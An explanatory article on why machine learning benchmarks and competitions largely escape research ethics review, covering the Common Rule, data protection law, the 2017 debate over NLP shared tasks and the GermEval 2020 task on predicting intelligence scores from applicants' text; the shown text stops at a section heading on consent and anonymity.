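# Ethics Review of Machine Learning Benchmarks and Competitions

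## What research ethics review covers, and why benchmarks usually fall outside it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. In a competition, teams submit systems and the organisers score them all on the same task. The annual Conference on Machine Translation holds several. Its organisers release texts in one language, each team sends back its system's translations, and the organisers rank the systems by the quality of the results. In language technology, the field that builds software for handling human language, such a competition is called a shared task.

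A university researcher who wants to interview patients or read their medical records must usually get approval from an ethics committee first. This committee is called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States and a Research Ethics Committee in most other countries. A researcher who wants to build a benchmark or run a competition usually doesn't need anyone's approval, even though this work can also cause harm. A benchmark may contain photographs of people who never agreed to appear in it, or questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon. A competition may promote a technique that employers or police forces then use badly. Should anyone review such work on ethical grounds, and if so who, when, and with what power to stop it? Any answer has to start from the existing review system, which was developed to deal with different problems.

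### Where ethics committees came from

Ethics committees are a response to researchers' abuse of people under their control. In 1947, the judges at Nuremberg who tried Nazi physicians for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners included ten principles for permissible experiments in their verdict, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. Later codes took this Nuremberg Code as their model. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of ethics committees and AI research, one reason was to let the medical profession regulate itself before governments stepped in.

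The American system owes more to a domestic scandal. For forty years, the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama observed the course of untreated syphilis in Black men. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the study included 399 men with the disease and 201 without. The researchers deceived the men about the study's nature and, when an effective treatment became available in the 1940s, withheld it so as not to interrupt the project.

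Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974, which created a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. *The Belmont Report* (1979) presents the commission's conclusions as three principles, each tied to a procedure. Respect for persons leads to informed consent. Beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and seek benefit, leads to a systematic weighing of risks and benefits. Justice leads to fair selection of subjects, so that researchers don't place the burdens of research on poor or captive people because they are easy to reach.

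Research ethics committees existed before the Belmont Report, although they are often said to have come out of it, including in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), an account of a review scheme at Stanford University. Committees had had the power to refuse research since the 1960s. The US health department issued guidelines in 1971, turned them into regulations in 1974, and later made the Belmont Report available to members of existing review boards. The commissioners gave these boards a rationale, which the federal government built on in 1991, when the health department and 15 other departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation known as the Common Rule. They revised it substantially in 2017, and researchers have had to comply with the new version since January 2019.

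*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how a review committee works. The committee must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific, and nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in reviewing a project. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it. It can also send someone to observe how researchers obtain consent, and it can suspend approval if a study causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. It normally reviews riskier studies again at least once a year. Nearly all the criteria for approval concern the people taking part. The committee must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that proper arrangements exist for consent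 and, where appropriate, privacy.

Animals have committees of their own because these questions do not fit them. A mouse cannot consent or withdraw, and "fair selection" means little when the researcher breeds the subjects. In the United States, Congress wrote animal committees into federal law in 1985, and they include a veterinarian. They mostly ask whether the researcher could replace the animals with something else, use fewer of them, or refine the procedure to cause less pain. The British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed this scheme in 1959. Prior review has therefore never depended entirely on there being a human participant to protect. Legislators extended it to another kind of harm when they thought that harm serious enough, and they wrote a separate test for it, but nobody has written one for benchmarks.

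### The Common Rule test, step by step

Whether an American project must go before an ethics committee depends on a few questions, the first of which is who funds it. The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that builds a benchmark with its own money is generally outside the rule, whatever the benchmark contains.

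The next question is whether the activity is research. Section 46.102 defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." It excludes journalism, oral history, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and authorised national security operations. Benchmarks easily meet this definition, because a team tests several models on the same questions and publishes the results so that others can draw conclusions from them.

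The next question is whether there is a human subject, and the definition begins with "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information. Each part matters. The dead do not qualify, and neither does a piece of software. Nor is it enough that people are involved in the work somewhere, since the information has to be about them. This is why, as Bernstein and colleagues report, committees at universities such as theirs treat a study whose topic is an algorithm as something other than human-subjects research. (The same two words, "about whom", cause a long-running dispute over the paid workers who write and label test data.)

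A living person whom the research is about is a human subject if the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction with that person and uses or analyses it, whether or not the information is private. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes to the person's surroundings made for the research. Interaction covers any communication or personal contact.

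If the investigator had no contact with the person, the Common Rule covers the research only if the information is both private and identifiable. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows who the person is or could readily find out. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, confirms that the rule does not cover research on private information that identifies no one.

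That standard concerns only whether the investigator could readily identify the people in the data. But researchers usually publish their benchmarks, and anyone who downloads one may have better tools or more patience for working out who those people are. The Congressional Research Service notes a concern among commentators that AI is making it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The drafters of the 2017 revision anticipated this kind of problem and required the agencies to reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" within a year, and at least every four years after that.

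### Exemptions, and the separate trigger of data protection law

A project can involve human subjects and still be exempt. Two of the eight exemptions in section 46.104 matter most for work on AI systems.

One exemption covers research that consists only of educational tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour. It applies if the researchers record the data in a form that does not identify people, or if disclosing the data would not expose anyone to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Otherwise, the research may still be exempt if a committee does a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

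The other covers secondary research, meaning the reuse of information that someone collected for another purpose. Researchers need no consent if the identifiable private information is publicly available, or if they record it without identifiers and do not contact the people concerned or try to re-identify them. As worded, the first condition depends on whether the data are available now, not on how they became available. Bernstein and colleagues point out that users may disagree with researchers who think public data are free to take, and that posting something publicly is not agreeing to its use in research. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many research ethics guidelines besides the American rule exempt publicly available and repurposed datasets. Much AI research relies on such data.

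Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the test is instead whether an organisation processes personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information need not be private, and the researcher need not have had any contact with the person. The GDPR may therefore cover a collection of public posts with their authors' names attached when the Common Rule does not. The organisation in charge must have a legal basis for using the data, and must assess the impact in advance if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. Replacing names with codes does not remove these duties while somebody can still reverse the substitution.

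Data protection duties fall on the organisation, and a public regulator enforces them, so they are not ethics review as such. The two overlap in practice. Ethics committees check whether researchers are complying with local data protection law, as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, and a university has a reason to send an application to its committee if the form mentions personal data. The United States has a narrower counterpart in health care. Hospitals and other bodies under the federal health privacy rule generally may not release identifiable records for research unless the patient authorises it or a review board waives the requirement. Secondary research under that rule is exempt from the Common Rule so that researchers don't have to satisfy both.

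### A worked example

Two chemists at an American university who have a federal grant might write 1,000 multiple-choice questions on school chemistry, with an answer key, run a language model on them, and publish the percentage it gets right.

The grant brings the investigators within reach of the Common Rule, and their work is research. But it falls outside the rule because they obtained information about a model and did not study any living individual. The two chemists are living individuals, but the information they put into the questions is about chemistry. Issues of interaction, privacy and exemptions therefore don't arise. Data protection law doesn't apply either, since the benchmark questions name nobody.

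Small changes to the design can make the work involve human subjects. If the chemists pay fifty undergraduates to take the same test, to compare the model with humans, the undergraduates are human subjects because the chemists are obtaining information about living individuals by interacting with them. The exemption for educational tests will probably apply, provided the chemists keep no names. If the chemists instead build medical questions from hospital notes, the patients are human subjects if the notes still identify them, but not if the hospital has already removed identifying details. Even with identifiable notes, the chemists may qualify for the exemption for secondary research if they copy out only information that identifies nobody, though the hospital must satisfy the privacy rule before it releases the notes.

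Nobody asks, at any step in any of these versions, how the score will be used. A school district may read that the model got 94 per cent and buy it as a tutor, and pupils may then learn wrong answers from it. This is downstream harm, meaning harm from the later use of what the research produced, and it would be the same whether or not fifty undergraduates had sat the test.

Most machine learning research, like most chemistry, involves no human subjects and so requires little ethics paperwork. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, includes a checklist from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its answer to the item on committee approval is "N/A", which the form's guidelines define as involving neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects, and its justification is also "N/A". In language technology, a survey by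 Santy and colleagues, summarised in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), found that 0.8 per cent of papers cite review by an ethics committee. That figure is hard to interpret because the remaining papers include both those that needed no review and those that needed it and went without. It does suggest that researchers in the field rarely deal with ethics committees.

### The clause on long-range effects

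Almost every discussion of AI and ethics review mentions one sentence of the Common Rule. Section 46.111(a)(2) requires committees to judge whether the risks to subjects are reasonable, and to leave out of that judgement any "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The Justice Department's parallel regulation contains the same sentence.

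So a committee may ask whether an interview will distress the person interviewed, but whether a government will later use the findings to cut that person's benefits is outside its remit. The sentence does not exclude harm that a third party (someone affected by a study who is neither a researcher nor an enrolled participant) suffers during the study, because that harm is neither long-range nor a result of applying knowledge. Institutions must also report unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others". Still, the approval criteria refer to risks to subjects, so a committee will find little textual basis for protecting bystanders.

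Bernstein and colleagues quote the clause as part of the definition of human-subjects research, and treat it as the reason committees decline to look at the social harms of AI. But the clause is separate from the definition. The definition, in section 46.102, determines which projects a committee sees, while the clause is one of the criteria for approval and applies only to projects already under review. Anyone who wants ethics committees to deal with downstream harm would need to change both. If Congress or the agencies removed only the clause, the chemists' benchmark would remain outside the system because it has no human subject. If they only widened the definition, committees would receive the benchmark but have to disregard the harm it was most likely to do.

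The clause also treats the benefits and harms of knowledge differently. When a committee decides whether a risk to subjects is justified, it may count the "importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result" in the study's favour, but the future damage that knowledge could do does not count against the study.

### Why the line is where it is

People explain the exclusion of benchmarks in different ways, and the explanations do not support the same conclusions.

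The usual explanation for this limit is historical. Ethics committees were created after researchers abused people in their studies, and the codes that followed all assume, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, a clear relationship between a researcher and a subject. This history explains well how the committees think, but it does little to justify the limit. It also doesn't fully fit the documents, because the Belmont Report did consider society at large. The report says that the risks of research may affect subjects, their families and society, and that risks to the immediate subject will "normally carry special weight", which is much weaker than saying that other risks carry none. It also assigns the longer-term risks of new knowledge to "members of the larger society", without naming a body to address them. In a footnote, the commissioners declined to make policy on social experimentation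 and left the matter to a successor.

The legal definition fully explains why a committee today would turn the chemists away without reading their questions, but it is a weak defence of that outcome, because the definition can be changed without an act of Congress. Under section 46.101(d), the head of an agency may require projects that the agency supports, and that the policy does not otherwise cover, to comply with some or all of it. Institutions can also go further voluntarily. Microsoft's research division has run a review programme with a wider remit since 2013, and Stanford has tied some of its grants to a separate panel on risks to society. The federal government is, if anything, moving the other way. The *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* from the Department of Health and Human Services, which administers the Common Rule, lists a revision that would expand the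 exemptions for certain low-risk research. The White House budget office released the wider regulatory plan on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda released* (2026). The proposal itself had still not been published in late September, according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to the change.

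A third account defends the line on its merits, as a limit on what a committee with a veto should be able to do. The clause's own example is effects on public policy. An economist might want to find out whether a welfare programme discourages people from working. If committee members could weigh how the answer would affect policy, supporters of the programme could block the study for fear of what it might find, and opponents could do the same to the next applicant. Committees are also poorly equipped to forecast the social effects of a dataset. The Ada Lovelace Institute, drawing on workshops with 42 people from research institutions and eight expert interviews, found that committee work is often voluntary and unpaid, that members often lack training in AI, and that a single committee will struggle to predict misuse or bias before a project has begun.

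This is a serious argument, and the only one of the three that would count against extending committee approval to benchmarks if the law were open for rewriting. But it doesn't easily explain why future benefit and future harm are treated differently, since the value of knowledge is no easier to forecast than the damage it might do. Some effects of AI research also arrive too soon to be called "long-range". The Ada Lovelace Institute found that less than a year passed between the first research on generating images from text, in 2020 and 2021, and commercial products selling the service. A committee that ignores such effects may be ignoring things that happen before the grant is spent. Most importantly, the argument establishes only that a committee should not be able to forbid research because of its possible consequences, and leaves open whether someone without that power should ask about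 them.

### Scrutiny and prior approval

Ethical scrutiny is any serious examination of whether and how a piece of work should be done. It can be a colleague's objection, a referee's report, an impact statement (a passage in which authors describe the possible effects of their work on society), or a critic's article ten years later. Prior approval is a form of scrutiny in which a designated body examines a plan, and the work cannot begin without its agreement. Under the Common Rule, researchers may "under no condition" start a project that requires certification before the committee has approved it.

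Whether a project has passed ethics review and whether it is ethically acceptable are separate questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists image recognition systems that purported to identify homosexuality or criminality among the controversial projects that passed institutional ethics review. Approval in such cases means that the committee was satisfied with how the subjects or their data were treated, not that the system was desirable. Benchmarks generally have no committee approval, and some have been publicly disputed for years. Saying that a project did not need approval therefore does not answer criticism of it. Finding something wrong with a benchmark is also not enough to show that a committee should have been able to prevent it.

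The Ada Lovelace Institute divides the ethical risks in research into three kinds. Ethics committees handle harms from the research process, such as a breach of privacy. Research integrity, meaning whether the work is honest, robust and replicable, is mostly left to peer reviewers, who see the work once it is finished. Researchers themselves are, in theory, responsible for anticipating broader effects on society, which committees do not usually evaluate. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) similarly describes the committees as concerned with direct effects on human subjects during or after a study, and less with what others do with the results.

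Complaints about benchmarks tend to concern integrity or social effects. Often the problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a test advertised as measuring reasoning may reward memory instead. Under the Common Rule, ethics committees consider research design because a badly designed study exposes its subjects to risk for no good purpose, and this reason does not apply when a study has no human subjects.

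That leaves peer review as the main check on a benchmark, and it comes late. Bernstein and colleagues make this objection to conferences that ask for ethical reflection when authors submit a paper. They would rather discuss ethics at the start, before researchers choose their data and evaluation methods. A benchmark consists of those two things, so by the time a referee reads the paper, the benchmark's creators have already collected the test data and fixed the scoring rule, and other groups may already be reporting results on the benchmark.

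## Competitions in language technology: an ethical framework proposed in 2017

In 2017, researchers at Dublin City University argued that competitions in language technology raise ethical problems even when no ethics committee has to approve them. Most of the problems they discussed concern research integrity, in particular whether teams describe their systems honestly and whether the top-ranked system is really the best.

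### How the competitions began

The competitions grew out of tests that the US government ran on research it funded. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a damaging report on machine translation, usually called the ALPAC report. According to Paroubek, Chaudiron and Hirschman (2007), in *Principles of Evaluation in Natural Language Processing*, the report led to a long and drastic cut in American funding for the subject, and evaluation then became a forbidden topic among researchers. Attitudes began to change in 1987, when American officials started a series of speech recognition tests. Tests of text understanding and document search followed in the 1990s, and European researchers organised their own from 1994. Funders had a reason to repeat the tests, because falling error rates between rounds showed that the money was having an effect.

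*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the earliest round, which tested speech recognition systems from two contractors of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency: Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. The National Bureau of Standards, where Pallett worked, picked 100 recorded sentences for each of two kinds of system and sent them out in the last week of February. Speakers also visited both contractors to read sentences aloud to the systems, which recognised three to five sentences in half an hour.

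Some of the problems that later worried the Dublin group already existed. BBN had written the 2,200 sentences from which the Bureau drew the test, although both contractors had the full set. Pallett banned the contractors from using test material to improve their systems' scores, but he listed so many exceptions that, he conceded, extensive re-use would amount to training on the test. He also noted that some of the systems' grammars fitted the full set of sentences, including the test sentences, so readers of his notes can discount the scores accordingly.

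Competitions later settled into a standard form, which Paroubek and colleagues divide into four phases. In the training phase, the organisers give teams data for adapting their systems to the task. Everyone then tries the procedure on a small sample in a dry run, whose results do not count because it may expose faults in the rules or the systems. In the evaluation phase, the teams run their systems on the full test data and the organisers compare the output with a gold standard, a set of reference answers. In the adjudication phase, the teams validate the results, usually before a workshop where they present their methods. Many competitions also have a closed track, in which teams may train only on the organisers' data, and an open track, in which they may add their own.

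### The argument of 2017

In *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) begin by distinguishing competitions in natural language processing (NLP) from other research. Scientists everywhere compete for jobs, grants and space in journals, but a shared task, unlike a laboratory experiment, is itself a contest because ranking the participants is part of the research.

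Parra Escartín and colleagues then draw on studies of other sciences to show that competition puts integrity under strain. McCain found in 1991 that geneticists competing for funding and publications became secretive and refused others access to their data. Mumford and Helton argued in 2001 that researchers who think badly of their rivals' intentions may behave worse themselves, reasoning that if others can do it, so can they. Finally, Parra Escartín and colleagues note that organisers had no common rules. Each series had its own habits, and organisers passed on little of what they had learned. The paper concludes that the field should agree on a framework before anything goes badly wrong.

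The middle step is the weakest, since none of this evidence comes from language technology. Parra Escartín and colleagues say that they know of no case in which trust between teams broke down, and that organisers entering their own competitions had not been a major problem. Their argument is therefore precautionary. It justifies asking organisers to disclose more, which is a small burden, but it would not justify giving somebody the power to stop a competition.

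Several of the potential issues they list concern what teams leave out. Participants usually have to submit a paper about their system, but they can describe it too abstractly for anyone else to rebuild, which keeps their advantage for next year. They also tend to report what worked and not what failed, so several groups may try the same failed approach without knowing it. When teams don't release their code, other researchers have to re-implement their systems. Some teams withdraw when they expect a poor result, because it is hard to convince funders that a team is excellent after it comes last, and companies may stay away to protect a product.

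Other issues concern the value of the ranking. Organisers and annotators (the people who label the data) sometimes enter their own competition after seeing the test data or handling similar material. Parra Escartín and colleagues think this can be justified, for example when few other groups work on the language. Teams with more computing power have an advantage that has little to do with their ideas. Teams that want to win will also tune a system to the scoring metric, whether or not this makes it more useful. A well-known example is BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores a translation by how closely its wording matches a reference translation. A sentence can have many good translations, so a system can raise its BLEU score without translating better. This is a failure of construct validity, as described in the previous section.

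These problems mostly put researchers at risk. Rivals may lose credit, and later groups may waste months on a method that someone has already found not to work. Users can also be harmed if a company or public body picks a system because it ranked first in a competition. None of these people are human subjects, and an ethics committee would not examine the causes of the harm.

### What "overlooking ethics" meant

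One item on the list changed meaning between 2017 and 2021. In their literature review, Parra Escartín and colleagues describe competitors who disregard ethical concerns, either altogether or because they expect their rivals to misbehave. For language technology, they call the item "unconscious overlooking of ethical concerns" and give a much milder example, in which teams describe their systems vaguely because earlier teams did so and there was no guideline against it. In *Sharing Is Caring*, a reply from the University of Groningen, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) remarked that the phrase really referred to vagueness in papers.

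In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) put a different idea first. They write that research teams and institutions tend to consider ethics only when a study involves humans, animals or personal data, so people who organise or enter a competition may not have ethics in mind. Vague reporting is now only an example of the problem. This claim is more interesting than the original because it makes the limits of committee review a cause of the problem. Researchers learn which projects raise ethical questions from the review forms they fill in, and they don't have to fill one in for a competition.

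They make the claim in a single sentence, without evidence, and don't pursue it far. They label seven questions in their survey of the field as "unconscious overlooking", including whether annotators may enter, when the organisers announce the metric, who gets credit as an author and how tight the deadlines are. No question covers whether organisers had thought about harm to people outside the competition.

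The survey itself needed approval because it questioned people. It began with a plain-language statement and a consent form, and the university's Research Ethics Committee approved it. Respondents were anonymous, and the questions covered matters like mailing lists and deadlines. A competition that used no personal data and enrolled no participants would not have needed this approval, whatever its subject.

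### The survey

The 30-question survey ran from 4 April 2017, the day of the workshop where the group presented its first paper, to 30 June. Parra Escartín and colleagues distributed it through mailing lists and social media, using a snowball sample, in which recipients pass the questionnaire on to others. They received 175 responses and analysed 167, excluding eight people who did not know what a shared task was. Of the 167, 65 had organised a competition.

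The most telling answers are about respondents' own conduct. Seventy per cent leaned towards saying that they reported positive results rather than negative ones, and 66 per cent that they tuned their systems to the metric rather than to real use. Forty per cent said they always tuned to the metric. Several defended this in the comments, arguing that the point of entering was to do well and that some tasks have no obvious application. People have little reason to exaggerate such habits, so these figures deserve more trust than respondents' opinions of other teams.

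Respondents also saw faults in how competitions worked. Eighty-one per cent agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage, and 64 per cent perceived a lack of replicability in some competitions. Some complained that organisers had changed the metric halfway through or altered the data labels while teams were training. Eighty-five per cent strongly agreed that organisers should state the metrics when they announce the competition, and 83 per cent strongly agreed that they should release the data afterwards. Respondents were more divided on whether organisers should be able to enter. Sixty per cent leaned towards allowing it and 40 per cent against, and many commenters on both sides asked for disclosure. On the whole, 62 per cent were satisfied with how competitions were run.

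The survey has several weaknesses. Parra Escartín and colleagues defend the sample as more than five times the textbook minimum of 30 responses, but size does not correct for who chose to answer. Researchers who cared about competitions or had a grievance were probably more likely to reply, and those who had given up on competitions less likely. Most questions used a four-point scale labelled only at the ends, with no "not sure" option, and many comments showed that people were guessing. Faults in the online form also lost some answers. For instance, only 89 people answered whether a lack of replicability is a problem (81 said it was).

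Some of the counts don't add up either. The paper reports that, of 167 respondents, 133 had taken part in a competition, nine had not and five had pulled out, which makes only 147. The analysis then refers to 138 participants, and the conclusion to 170 respondents. None of this reverses a result as lopsided as the one on metrics. But the survey shows only that many experienced people in 2017 recognised these problems and wanted clearer information. It is a poor guide to how common the problems were.

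### The Shared Task Organisation Checklist

Parra Escartín and colleagues used the answers to compile a checklist of 36 questions under four headings. Organisers can answer these questions on the competition's website and again in the paper that reports its findings.

Half of the questions come under "Transparency". Organisers state whether they, their annotators and their evaluators may enter, which teams they are inviting, whether the track is open or closed, and whether the timetable is realistic. They also say how they collected and checked the data, and whether they verified the licences, protected private or sensitive information, and paid crowd workers fairly.

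The twelve questions under "Reporting and Replicability" deal with the papers and materials that teams must produce. They include whether every team must describe its system and whether there is a template. Others are whether teams may add supplementary material, whether the organisers encourage them to analyse their errors, and whether they must release code and data as far as licences allow.

The three questions under "System Ranking" are whether teams may choose not to be ranked, whether teams near the bottom may remain anonymous, and whether the organisers could publish only the top scores. These options are meant to stop teams from withdrawing, but they partly conflict with the wish for more negative results. An anonymous team can still explain why its method failed, but if the organisers publish only the best scores, other researchers lose much of the evidence about which methods did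 badly.

Under "Metrics", organisers say whether they have announced all the measures they will use for ranking and whether they will share the evaluation scripts.

The checklist has no right answers, and an organiser who intends to enter their own competition meets its requirements by saying so. Nobody reviews the answers, so the checklist's effect depends on readers noticing them. This fits its stated purpose of prompting organisers rather than prescribing what they do, but it also means the checklist can do little about a competition whose subject is itself the problem. Only the questions on privacy and crowd workers' pay plainly protect people other than the contestants, and none covers who might use the winning system or against whom. Parra Escartín and colleagues accept that some events need further consideration, and cite GermEval 2020, a disputed German competition on predicting intelligence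 scores from text.

### Progress before fairness

Nissim and colleagues answered the original paper in the same year to find out how large the problems were. They reviewed about 100 competitions held between 2014 and 2016 in five well-known series, a sample they call arbitrary. They report that organisers took part in 5.8 per cent of the competitions, typically small ones. The average field was 3.5 teams where organisers took part, against 12.1 for teams with no company members. They suggest that the small fields can also explain why organisers did so well.

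That explanation is doubtful. Nissim and colleagues measured success on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last, and the organisers averaged 0.08, while teams with no company members averaged 0.52. The scale adjusts for the size of the field, so a team placed at random would average 0.5 in a field of three or thirty. The organisers therefore did far better than chance. They may have known the problem best, since people tend to organise competitions on subjects they have worked on for years, or they may have gained from knowing the data, but the averages don't show which.

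The 5.8 per cent also looks like a share of entries rather than competitions. Nissim and colleagues counted 56 entries by organisers, far too many for six competitions with three or four teams each. But 56 is 5.8 per cent of 966, the total for all the groups of teams they list. If the figure is a share of entries, organisers appeared in more than 5.8 per cent of competitions.

They disagree with the Dublin group mainly on principle. They argue that advancing research should take priority over ensuring a fair contest, and that equality between competitors is desirable only if it does not hinder research. In 2013 a team got the highest scores in a machine translation competition by using a terabyte of memory, which raised its BLEU score by about 0.8 per cent. The other teams probably did not have that much memory. A rule against such machines would have made the contest more even, but researchers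 would not have learned what the extra memory could do.

Nissim and colleagues also thought closed tracks had become impractical, since most leading systems relied on components trained on outside data. They proposed replacing them with a public track, in which teams could use any code, data or models that others could freely obtain afterwards. Teams that could not share would enter a separate proprietary track. The competition would still be unequal in its first year, but everyone could start the next one with the winners' tools.

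This argument is persuasive about resources but less so about conflicts of interest, which Nissim and colleagues regard as irrelevant so long as organisers disclose them. If a team has seen the test data, its score overstates how well its method would do on new text, so the ranking misleads researchers about the method as well as being unfair to the other teams. Readers who know about the conflict still can't tell how much the score is inflated. Nissim and colleagues also report that organisers in their sample did not always disclose that they had entered their own competitions.

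The two groups are closer in practice than their principles suggest, as both want fuller papers, reports of failure and open materials. Neither pays much attention to people outside the field. Ranking progress above fairness between contestants does not settle whether progress on a particular task is worthwhile.

### What organisers have adopted since

A few organisers acted on the 2017 paper quickly. In a competition on generating text from structured data, Dušek and colleagues let teams in the lower half of the ranking withdraw or have their names removed. The organisers of a 2017 competition on spoken language learning discussed conflicts of interest, anonymity and gaming in their report. In 2020 a team from Canada's National Research Council published a statement on how it separated its organisers from its participants in a translation competition.

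The largest changes have come at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and they resemble the Groningen proposal more than the Dublin one. WMT (2025) replaced its open and closed tracks with a constrained track, in which teams must publish their models, and an unconstrained track without limits. Under the WMT (2026) rules for the general translation task, teams in the constrained track may train on any data and use any model that lets them release the result for at least non-commercial use. The final system must have fewer than 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Teams may still use larger models during development, so the limit evens out the size of the systems but not the resources behind them.

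WMT also requires every team to write a paper and complete a questionnaire about its model. For 2026 its organisers planned to have people judge almost all submissions. They also decided not to publish a preliminary ranking by automatic metrics, which reduces the reward for tuning a system to such a metric. Conflicts of interest have received less attention. The sponsors of the 2026 task include Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, all of which build language models, and Tencent's Hunyuan was the best constrained system in 2025. The task description has no rule on whether organisers or sponsors may enter.

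Checklists have meanwhile become routine for ordinary papers in the field, with discouraging results. The organisers of EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology, published the completed responsible-research checklists of all accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, 44.9 per cent of the explanations that authors gave for answering "no" were empty or inadequate, and 6 per cent of the checklists contradicted themselves. Fifty-three per cent of authors dismissed potential risks or social effects. Jinnath and Zhao treat this as surface compliance, which may be too harsh on papers that carry little risk. Still, authors had to complete this checklist to submit a paper, whereas competition organisers can ignore theirs.

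Organisers of some competitions now face a decision on their proposals before they start. NeurIPS has its own rules for competitions, and SemEval, a long-running annual series on the analysis of meaning in text, has added ethics to its selection process. In the *Second Call for Task Proposals* for SemEval 2021, due in March 2020, the chairs asked proposers to address only privacy, confidentiality and security. A year later, the call for 2022 also required an assessment of ethical concerns, including the "potential for systems to cause harm". By spring 2024, when the chairs issued the *Call for Task Proposals* for 2025, "Ethical" had become one of six selection criteria. Proposers were to avoid personally identifiable information and medical decision-making, especially on mental health, and the chairs would not accept tasks aimed at identifying specific people. They kept the criterion in the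 *First Call for Task Proposals* for 2026, and SemEval applied it again to proposals for 2027, which were due in April 2026.

This is prior approval by a conference series rather than a university. Experts read the plan before the competition exists, and the competition cannot run at SemEval unless the chairs accept it. The reviewers can also consider what a system might later do to people, which the Common Rule tells ethics committees to leave aside. But they are specialists in the subject, not in ethics, and the criterion is worded mainly as compliance with privacy policies, though its examples are not meant to be exhaustive. The chairs do not say how much potential harm would be too much. If they reject a proposal, the group can still offer the same competition to another workshop.

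## GermEval 2020: a competition to predict intelligence scores from text

GermEval is a series of competitions on processing German text. In December 2019 researchers at the University of Hamburg and NORDAKADEMIE, a small private college in northern Germany, announced a GermEval competition on the "Prediction of Intellectual Ability and Personality Traits from Text". Within a day other researchers were calling on them to cancel it. The organisers refused and held it in June 2020 under a new name. The critics objected to the subject of the competition rather than to how the organisers ran it.

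### What the teams had to predict

NORDAKADEMIE combines a degree with training at a company, and it gets more applicants than it can accept. Since 2011 applicants have taken an aptitude test that includes maths and English sections, an IQ test and a picture exercise called the Motive Index. In the picture exercise, they look at ambiguous drawings and write short answers to questions such as who the main person is and what that person is feeling. Psychologists who use such exercises believe that the answers reveal implicit motives, meaning unconscious desires for things like power or achievement, and that these motives predict people's long-term behaviour.

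*GermEval 2020 Task 1* (Johannßen, Biemann and colleagues, 2020), the organisers' companion paper, describes the data for both parts of the competition. Subtask 1, the ranking subtask, used the picture answers of 2,595 applicants, who had each written 30 answers averaging about 15 words. The organisers took three school grades (German, English and mathematics) and two IQ scores (language and logic) for each applicant. They converted each of the five to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all applicants, then ranked the applicants by the sum.

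Teams could train their systems on the answers, scores and ranks of 2,076 applicants and tune them on another 260. For the final test, they had to rank the remaining 259 applicants from their answers alone. The organisers scored each system by the correlation between its ranking and the real one, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guessing. They called the ranking "artificial" because the college does not rank applicants in this way. It rejects the roughly 10 per cent who fall well below a threshold on a significant number of the test's parts, and the companies that provide the training make the final choice.

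The ranking probably contained a mistake. Çöltekin (2020), whose *Predicting Educational Achievement Using Linear Models* was the winning entry in this subtask, noticed that the language IQ scores had a variance of 0.000013, when standardised scores should have a variance of 1. If so, language IQ added almost nothing to the total, and the ranking in a competition notorious for predicting intelligence was based mostly on school marks, with three grades and only one IQ score.

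Subtask 2, the motive subtask, used a related picture test that more than 14,600 volunteers had taken. Researchers at the University of Trier had labelled each answer with one of five motives (power, affiliation, achievement, freedom or none) and one of six levels, which describe how the person regulates emotion in pursuing the motive. Teams had to assign 20,900 unlabelled answers to the 30 possible combinations. For example, the answer "She gets scolded, but wants to save face" was labelled freedom, level 5. Systems were scored by macro F1, which measures how well a system finds the answers that belong to each label without including others. It gives every label equal weight, so a system could not do well just by favouring power, which accounted for 41 per cent of the training answers.

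### Consent and anonymity

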